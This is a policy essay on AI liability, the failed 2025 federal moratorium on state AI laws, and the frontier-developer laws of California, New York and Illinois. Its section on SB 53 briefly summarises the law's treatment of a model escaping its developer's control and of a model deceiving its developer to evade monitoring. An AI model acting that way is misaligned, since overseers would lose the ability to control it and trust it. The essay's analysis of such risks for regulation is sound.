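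### The party that can prevent harm most cheaply

Economists and lawyers often assign liability to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Suppose a flaw in a model will cause $10 million of damage. The developer could fix it for $1 million, while 200 businesses using the model would each have to spend $50,000 to work around it, or $10 million in total. If the developer is liable, it will pay for the repair and society will save $9 million. If only the businesses are liable, the developer has less reason to fix the flaw.

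*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that studies tend to identify developers as the least-cost avoiders, the parties able to prevent harm at the lowest cost, especially as models become more autonomous and deployers know less about them than developers do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) describes a growing consensus among scholars on this point, with many caveats, but does not itself argue for it. The evidence looks less settled than these papers suggest. The 2024 paper cites work on medical AI by the law professors Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, whom Curl and Rozenshtein quote as finding that neither the developer nor the hospital is quite in position to prevent harm at the lowest cost. The answer also depends on the type of harm. The Cato Institute observes that if a brokerage uses a general-purpose model and breaks securities law, the brokerage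 was much better placed than the developer to prevent the violation, because it knows the rules and may employ a team to comply with them.

Curl and Rozenshtein suggest a rough division of responsibility. Developers and deployers are probably best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, such as a chatbot that invents medical facts. Responsibility for deliberate misuse may fall on the user, who chose to do harm. For material that is harmful in any context, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, everyone in the chain might share liability. They add that reasonable people will disagree about which party could prevent a given harm at the lowest cost.

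Looking for the one party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost can also be a mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, under which a rule that exempts one of several parties able to reduce a harm encourages that party to spend too little on prevention. This applies well to AI because the developer, the deployer and the user each know things that the others don't, and deployers often have less technical skill than developers, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). Developers do not know how customers will use their models, which gives Perault some support. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that downstream companies can change the product itself, and that the law usually limits liability to harms a defendant could have foreseen. However,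 *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software providers have sometimes passed the management of risk to their users, which can fail when the users do not control the software.

a16z's guide answers the least-cost-avoider argument directly. It concedes that developers and deployers can change a product's design and users cannot. But it worries about an application that refuses illegal requests by default and gives in only after a user has tried many manipulative prompts. To bring that small risk close to zero, the company might make everyone fill in fixed forms or refuse whole subjects, and the product would become much less useful.

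This is a good argument against holding developers liable for every misuse. Ramakrishnan makes a similar one using the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks almost any court would refuse to hold the developer liable just for releasing such a model. But he would keep liability for careless developers. A duty of reasonable care, which the final version of SB 1047 included among its duties, doesn't require a company to eliminate every risk.

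### A fraud run through an app

A small company might sell an app for making business phone calls that runs on a model it pays a large developer to access. A criminal could open an account under a false name and have the app call retired people while posing as their bank. Ball suggests that AI agents might soon make 10,000 successful frauds possible in a day. If each victim lost $400, the criminal would take $4 million.

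The criminal chose to commit the fraud and deserves most of the blame. But a16z's presumption of user liability will not stop the next fraud if the criminal lives abroad and nobody knows who it is. The app company could have checked the customer's identity, limited new accounts to a few hundred calls a day, or noticed that thousands of calls used the same story about a frozen account. These precautions are fairly cheap. The developer knows less about the context, and a single request for a polite call from a bank looks legitimate, since real banks make such calls. It can still train the model to refuse more obviously fraudulent requests. It also serves many apps, so it might recognize the same script when the criminal moves to another app.

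The police can easily find the developer and the app company, but may never find the criminal. The developer can probably pay, but the app company may have little money and the criminal has hidden the proceeds.

Suppose a court finds both companies careless and assigns 80% of the fault to the criminal, 15% to the app company and 5% to the developer. a16z wants "several" liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share. The victims would collect $600,000 from the app company and $200,000 from the developer, or 20 cents for every dollar they lost. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, warns that when blame shifts from an AI system to its user, the victim may recover less, because users usually have less money than deployers. It proposes "joint and several" liability for negligent deployers and users, which lets a victim collect one defendant's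 share from the other. The app company would then owe up to $3.8 million, which might bankrupt it. The study acknowledges that the rule could burden small companies, but suggests that jurors would not find an innocent deployer careless just to get a victim paid.

For a fraud like this one, a duty on the app company would probably prevent the most harm at the lowest cost, and a lighter duty on the developer would catch some of the fraud the app company missed. Prosecuting the criminal is necessary, but it leaves most victims uncompensated and does little to deter criminals who expect to escape.

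### The same fraud with downloaded weights

Now suppose the criminal downloads a model's published weights and runs them on rented computers. There is no app company, and the developer has no account to close. Ball accepts that developers of open models often cannot monitor use and cannot guarantee other safeguards, because anyone with the weights can remove them, often at little cost. So the firm's premise about open models correctly describes what happens after release.

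The developer does control what happens before release, including what to test and whether to publish at all. The essay *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, argues that each party should answer for the choices it controlled, which for a developer means training and release. Ramakrishnan describes staged release, in which a developer might first give a model to the operators of critical computer systems so that they can fix weaknesses before the public gets it. Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that giving a model away does not excuse carelessness, and compares the contrary view to a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would reduce the developer's share of liability when someone downstream removes the safeguards, and increase the share of whoever removed them or used the resulting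 model.

Finding someone to hold responsible is harder than in the first version. An American developer is easy to identify, but an American court may have no practical power over one in China. The business that rented out the computers may have the only customer record. If the criminal disappears and the developer took reasonable care, the victims may recover nothing.

A duty on the developer would also do little to prevent this crime. Models that can write a convincing phone script are already public, and a criminal who could not get one would download another. The open-model objection therefore succeeds for ordinary fraud. It is much weaker when a new model can do something far more dangerous that no public model can do yet, such as help make a pathogen. The developer's decision whether to publish is then the last chance to withhold that help, because nobody can recall the copies. A duty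 to test first might only delay public access to it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that open models catch up with closed ones in only a few months, but that delay could still help the people preparing defenses.

Federal policy seems to have moved the other way. The Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open models, including Chinese ones that many American startups use (MacCarthy 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

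### Startups, and regulating the company instead of the model

Perault is right that compliance weighs more heavily on small companies. A $500,000 audit would take a tenth of the budget of a startup that spends $5 million a year, but only one ten-thousandth of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion. The usual reply is to exempt small developers, as SB 1047 tried to do with its thresholds for computing power and training cost.

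a16z distrusts such thresholds. In a conversation that a16z published about what counts as an AI startup, Guido Appenzeller compared a law of this kind to a time bomb, and Perault said thresholds should measure a company's presence in the market rather than its spending on training. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold for the number of operations could cover companies that nobody meant to regulate, although the California legislature added the $100 million minimum to SB 1047 to limit that problem.

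Ball and Ramakrishnan share much of this criticism. They recall that in September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that improved by taking more time to reason about a question, along with a smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's computing threshold. It is also difficult to measure how much computing a model used. A legislature would have to decide whether to count a failed training run that the company restarted, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. If two states decided differently, one state's law could cover a model that the other's did not.

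They propose to regulate the company instead. In their sample wording, a company becomes a "covered frontier developer" if it spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law's duties would apply to the company's activities as a whole, including how it protects its secrets, screens its staff and uses models internally. This avoids having to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, which is a problem for laws that apply to models. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the AI it was building or running.

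A company might try to stay below the limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already handle this tactic in banking and labor law, and there are few frontier companies. The paper leaves open what the duties should be. It describes some form of disclosure as justified, but its structure could also support supervision as strict as that of nuclear plants.

The startup objection is much weaker when the threshold is $1 billion, because a company that spends that much on research in one year can afford lawyers. The objection still applies to laws that cover developers of any size, such as Colorado's 2024 act. Startups would also pay indirectly, since many buy access to the large developers' models and Curl and Rozenshtein expect developers to pass compliance costs on to customers. But that is a smaller burden than complying themselves.

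Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their proposal has a different weakness. A small company that spent $50 million on a specialized biology model would be exempt however dangerous the model was. Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047. If dangerous abilities spread to many models behind the frontier, regulating a few large companies would not be enough, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this. They doubt that limits on possessing powerful models would work without close international cooperation, and they worry about the effect on personal liberty. They would spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and would still regulate the companies at the frontier.

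### What use rules cost deployers

The cost of use rules depends on their type. Ball distinguishes prosecuting people who have broken the law from requiring businesses to take precautions before any harm occurs. Perault wants prosecution, but many of the use rules that legislators have proposed require precautions, and those rules can cover far more businesses than a law on frontier developers would.

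Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until mid-March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments wherever a system made a decision with a "material impact" on a person's access to things like jobs, loans, insurance or health care. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that it could include small steps toward the final one. An employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's software decides who sees the advertisement, or to ask a chatbot for help writing the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business in this position, but the bill exempted companies that the federal government classifies as small, so the example fits a larger employer better.

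Under a law regulating AI use, deployers would have to answer technical questions about models that even experts might struggle to answer. Some businesses would give up on AI, and others would leave every decision about it to senior managers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would harm the economy, because the benefits of a general-purpose technology come mostly from many people trying it out in their own work. A rule written today could also prohibit better uses that nobody has thought of yet.

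A light rule on deployers has a different problem, which Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analyze with a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In the model, a developer makes a general-purpose system with a certain level of safety, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular market and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

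For example, suppose each unit of safety brings in $2 million, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost in millions of dollars is the square of the safety it adds. Each company adds half a unit, because adding more would cost it more than it would gain in revenue. The finished product has a safety level of 1, and each company makes a profit of $750,000.

Then the government orders the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.9 and requires nothing of the developer. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 in any case, so it adds no safety. The specialist's profit falls to $90,000, the developer's rises to $900,000, and the product ends up less safe than it was with no rule. If the government also required the developer to supply at least 0.6, the specialist would add its usual 0.5 and the product would reach 1.1. A much stricter rule on the specialist alone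 could also raise safety, but the specialist would pay for nearly all of it.

The model reduces safety to one number, assumes that customers pay for it, and includes no criminals. It also concerns minimum standards, while Perault proposes punishment after harm occurs. But Shavell's point about exempt parties suggests a similar risk under Perault's approach. If only deployers and users can be punished for harm, a developer can leave more of the safety work to them. Many deployers would be startups that build products on someone else's AI model, and a16z wants AI policy to protect startups.

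## The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 2025

In March 2025, *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) made Andreessen Horowitz's case to the White House for federal leadership on AI models. In May, House Republicans went much further. They added a clause to the budget bill that contained the core of President Trump's tax and spending plans. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, including laws on how people used AI, which the firm had been willing to leave to the states.

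### What the House passed

The House passed *HR 1* on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. The bill would have barred state and local governments, for ten years after enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The same section included $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems, partly with commercial AI. States could still have passed such laws, but Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that they were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce.

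The definition of an automated decision system covered any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produced a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. A statistical formula for rating rental applicants would have qualified, even if nobody involved thought of it as AI.

One of the two exceptions let a state enforce any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the House added this exception, along with the words about interstate commerce, shortly before the vote. Cantwell pointed out that a state could therefore have prosecuted someone for spreading an AI-generated sexual image, but the person shown in it could not have sued under a state law written for such images. The exception depended on the kind of penalty, not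 on how dangerous the conduct was. California's SB 1047 would have been unenforceable because it relied on civil penalties, while a legislature could perhaps have saved a trivial rule by making it a crime to break it.

The other exception was for laws whose main purpose was to help AI, by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits. Such a law could not impose substantive requirements on AI unless federal law also imposed them, or they came from a generally applicable law that treated comparable systems without AI the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost. The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so a law had to meet all of them. Read literally, the exception did not cover ordinary negligence law, whose main purpose is not to help AI. A state could have argued that negligence law does not regulate AI and so needs no exception, but a court would have had to decide.

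### Why the Senate tied it to broadband money

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills. A budget reconciliation bill can pass with a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Any senator can object to such a provision, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) quotes Representative Jay Obernolte telling a House committee that the moratorium was a "necessary term and condition" of spending the $500 million. This argument was weak because the money was for the Commerce Department's own computers, and the ban would have applied to every state whether or not the department spent any of it.

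Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, needed to tie the moratorium more closely to the budget. On June 5 his committee released a version that made the moratorium a condition of receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays to extend internet service. The bill would have added $500 million to the program's existing $42.45 billion. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains that the change made it easier to get a favorable opinion from the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules. The House clause would have displaced state law directly, while under the Senate clause a state would have agreed not to enforce its AI laws in return for money.

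The two parties disagreed about how much money was at stake. In Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, the Senate Commerce Committee's majority describes the pause as voluntary and says it would bind only states that took a share of the new $500 million. The committee's Democratic staff thought every state would have to certify that it was complying before any internet provider could receive money for a project. Their example was Utah, which already had an AI law and a BEAD allocation of $317 million.

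Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, thought a court would most likely agree with the Democrats. The parliamentarian reopened her review and allowed the provision only if its conditions applied to the new money alone, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Arnold and Bullock found the same problem in the text as it stood on the afternoon of June 30, hours before the final vote.

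On Cruz's reading, the condition was fairly mild. $500 million split equally among 50 states is $10 million each, which a large state might have given up to keep its AI laws. On the Democrats' reading, a state that kept an AI law could have lost its whole broadband program. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concludes that tying the moratorium to broadband money backfired because opponents could warn rural states about their internet funding as well as their AI laws.

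### The compromise between Cruz and Blackburn

According to The Texas Tribune (2025), the moratorium's strongest opponents included the Republican senators Rand Paul, Ron Johnson, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn. Blackburn, of Tennessee, wanted to protect state laws on child sexual abuse material and on imitations of recording artists. One such law, Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act, gives people rights over the use of their voices, including simulated ones.

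On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a new text that cut the pause from ten years to five. It also let states go on enforcing some kinds of generally applicable law, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness, but only if these laws addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

*The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) argued that this condition probably defeated the purpose of the list. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI imitations, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily call that disproportionate. A company facing enforcement could probably have sued to stop it, so even a weak argument would have delayed a state. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued instead that the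 new words only clarified an exemption that generally applicable laws already had. That may be true of an old fraud statute, but it doesn't help with the laws Blackburn cared about, several of which legislators wrote because of AI.

Cantwell made broader claims. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, she warned that the amendment would override laws against automated telemarketing calls, including a 1981 Arkansas law, because those laws treat automated dialing differently from dialing by a person. This follows fairly naturally from the amendment's definitions. She also said that parents and school districts suing social media companies would have to prove that the law they relied on put no undue burden on the company. The clause she quoted does not specify who has the burden of proof, although defendants would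 certainly have invoked the clause.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it. She said in a statement that the language could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the failure of the compromise, which he said Trump had called "a terrific agreement" (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

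### The vote of July 1, 2025

Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell that struck the moratorium from the bill. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, and Trump signed it on July 4.

Fewer senators opposed the idea than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed, as did many Republicans who had been ready to pass it in a larger bill. Still, opposition outside the Senate was wide. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent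 signed a letter against it.

Democrats mostly defended consumer protection. Cantwell said Congress could not "just run over good state consumer protection laws" and mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Edward Markey of Massachusetts stressed children's safety online, and in the House Frank Pallone had called the clause a "giveaway to big tech". Blackburn shared the concern about children but did not object to preemption itself. She wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy first, and to let those override state laws.

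The main objection in both parties was that the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, raised the objection in a floor speech on June 3, which appears in the Congressional Record as *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often opposes technology regulation, raised it too. Blackburn listed the bills on privacy and digital imitation that Congress had failed to pass and said, "you know who has passed it? It is our states."

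Under the House text, nobody could have enforced the duty in Colorado's 2024 act to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and no federal law would have imposed a similar one. A rejected job applicant could probably still have sued the employer under an ordinary discrimination law.

Supporters regarded the gap as temporary. Obernolte hoped the pause would not need to last all ten years. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, called it "a pragmatic compromise that prioritizes getting regulation right over getting it fast." Their case has some merit, because every new state law gives another legislature a reason to resist a federal law, as Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argued in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*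 (2026).

But the ban in the House text would have run for ten years whether or not Congress passed a federal law, and companies free of state rules would have had less reason to ask for one. A shorter pause that ended early if Congress failed to act would have answered much of this objection.

### The defense bill

In mid-November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump endorsed the idea on social media the next day (Alvarez 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the effort. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state laws.

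Some drafts would have added a narrow set of federal standards, which shows that the summer's objection had some effect. But the defense committees' leaders in both parties did not want the fight in their bill, and several Republican governors opposed the provision. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Nine days later Trump signed an executive order that, among other things, again made some broadband money depend on a state's AI laws. Obernolte's narrower three-year proposal followed in 2026.

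### What the patchwork costs

Obernolte, Cruz's allies and the industry all relied on the claim that 50 different sets of rules would slow AI down. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, said in committee that big companies could cope with the patchwork but small ones could not. Few of them quantified the effect, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, did so while Congress was considering the defense bill. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035.

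Of this, $39 billion would come from cheaper federal contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend about $1.3 trillion over the decade on professional services such as consulting and accounting. Its own research found that workers who use AI are 15% more productive, and it assumes that preemption would raise adoption by 20%. It multiplies the two to get a 3% saving, or $39 billion. The paper gives no evidence for the 20%, and the multiplication works only if another fifth of the whole workforce starts using AI. If 40% of workers already used it, a 20% increase would add only 8% of the workforce, and the saving would be 1.2%, or about $16 billion. In either case, the government would save the full amount only if contractors passed on all of their savings.

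The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts with a forecast from Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035. That is about $660 billion a year, and the government collects roughly 17.3% of output in taxes, which gives $114 billion in 2035. Adding the smaller amounts for earlier years gives the $561 billion.

The forecast covers AI's whole effect on the economy, and CCIA credits all of it to preemption. Its table compares a future with preemption and the full gain from AI to a future with no gain from AI. The $561 billion would be right only if state laws wiped out all the growth AI was going to bring. CCIA does not believe this itself, since it says only that adoption would probably "slow significantly", and it reports that AI is already making workers more productive while state laws are in force. If state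 laws held back a tenth of the gain, the lost revenue would be $56 billion. The paper gives no basis for estimating the share, and it leaves out any harm that state laws might prevent.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the savings at up to $269 billion. The later paper's total was more than double that, even though its estimate of contract savings fell from $65 billion to $39 billion. The total rose because the later paper used a different growth forecast and let the gain build up from year to year. It had no new measurement of what state laws cost.

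The paper's counts of legislation are more reliable. Using a list kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures, CCIA found that by July 10, 2025, state legislators had introduced 1,134 AI bills that year and enacted 131, or about 12%. Ten states had enacted none. Texas led with 12, followed by North Dakota and Utah with 10 each, while New York had enacted five and California three. These counts leave out laws enacted later in the year, including California's law on frontier developers.

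Most of those 131 laws are unlikely to burden companies that train models. Among the state AI laws of 2024, only Colorado's put extensive duties on development. Cantwell's staff had reason to make the moratorium look sweeping, but only three of the 18 entries in their summary of the laws it would block clearly put duties on companies that build AI systems: two California transparency laws and the Colorado act. The rest deal with topics such as political deepfakes, rent-setting software and state agencies' own use of AI.

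The number of state AI laws does not measure how much they conflict. CCIA predicts that each state will pass two or three AI laws a year, each conflicting with some other state's law, but it does not name two enacted laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Utah requires certain businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, and Maine forbids companies to mislead customers into thinking a chatbot is human. A business that tells customers in every state when they are dealing with AI would probably satisfy both laws.

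Industry groups have offered other figures for the cost of compliance. ACT (2025), a trade group, cites a study funded by the European Union that found compliance makes up about 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. Crenshaw, for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado's act would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. The act had not taken effect when the projection was made, and because of the court order of April 2026, the projection cannot yet be checked against Colorado's experience. Both figures also concern the cost of having rules, which a strict federal law would impose as well. Supporting the patchwork argument would take evidence of the extra cost of having rules that differ between states.

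That extra cost depends on details that a count of bills leaves out, such as whether states accept the same paperwork. Cantwell's staff list 17 states whose privacy laws require companies to assess the risks of some automated processing of personal data. Suppose one assessment costs $20,000. If every state requires its own, a company operating in all 17 pays $340,000. If the states accept the same document with $1,000 of changes for each state after the first, it pays $36,000. Replacing all of them with one $20,000 federal assessment would save the company $320,000 in the first case and $16,000 in the second.

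## California, New York and Illinois pass laws on frontier developers

The Senate's vote of July 2025 left the states free to keep passing AI laws, and three soon passed laws regulating the kind of company that SB 1047 would have covered. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December and rewrote it the following March. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. All three laws put duties on developers, but none bars a company from releasing a dangerous model.

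SB 53 grew out of Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The experts he had asked for advice published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, which favored more disclosure by developers and more testing by outsiders. Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, was by then promoting SB 53, a milder bill. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it (California Legislature, 2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation.

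### What SB 53 requires

The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A company with a model above the compute threshold and $80 million in revenue therefore has only the lighter duties, unless its affiliates' revenue brings the total above $500 million.

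Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A phone fraud that cost its victims $4 million would fall far below the damage threshold.

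A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is its plan for managing these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects. They include how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights, whether it uses outside testers, and how it handles risks from internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. The company chooses how to address each subject. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and explain the change.

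Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap suggested that Congress might require a similar list of facts. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company can put all of this in the system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

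Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count as incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury. A catastrophe also counts. The only incident that doesn't require harm to have already happened is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a foreign government copied a company's best model but had not yet used it, SB 53 would not require a report, while SB 1047 would have required one within 72 hours.

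Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.

The act protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

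Only the attorney general can sue for breaches of the publication and reporting duties, for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that meets the $500 million threshold. SB 1047 had a far higher cap but penalized only violations that had caused harm or an imminent threat, whereas under SB 53 a developer can be fined just for a missing document. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the young company with $80 million in sales must report incidents but faces no fine under the act if it fails to.

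### New York's rewrite

The New York legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before SB 53 had taken its final form. In July, the Carnegie Endowment counted it among the three most significant recent state bills on frontier AI, at a time when legislators were putting more weight on transparency and less on liability. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after agreeing with the legislature to change it. In an accompanying memorandum, she complained that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

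The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the new article before it took effect and replaced it with one that follows SB 53, in many places word for word. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported on March 27 that Hochul had signed the bill, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

California's framework must describe how the company "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while New York's must describe "in detail" how the company handles them. New York's act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 defined its developers by any connection to California, and this was one of Andreessen Horowitz's complaints about SB 1047 in 2024.

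New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Every large frontier developer must file a statement of its ownership, renew it every two years, and pay its share of the office's expenses. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, earlier versions of the bill had no such charge. The rewritten act has no whistleblower section.

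### The Illinois audit

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the Illinois bill as broadly bipartisan and shows that it passed the legislature by May 29, 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Capitol News Illinois reported that he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" and blamed their inaction on special interests.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's definitions and New York's 72-hour deadline and ownership filings. From January 1, 2028, it also requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, the one major duty that the other two states dropped. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its framework, transparency and disclosure duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must have access to unredacted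 documents, although the company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no notes.

Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the act. It also doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate, so a company that promised little and did what it promised should pass.

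### How much the three laws overlap

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; amendments by March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California |
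| Published framework | Ten subjects | Same ten, "in detail" | Same ten as California |
| Transparency report | At each major release | Same contents | Same contents, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
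| Whistleblowers | Safety staff protected; anonymous internal channel | No provision | Safety staff protected; anonymous internal channel; all staff protected when reporting violations |
| Ownership filing and fee | None | Every two years, with a share of the state's costs | Every year, with a share of the state's costs |
| Receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
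| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

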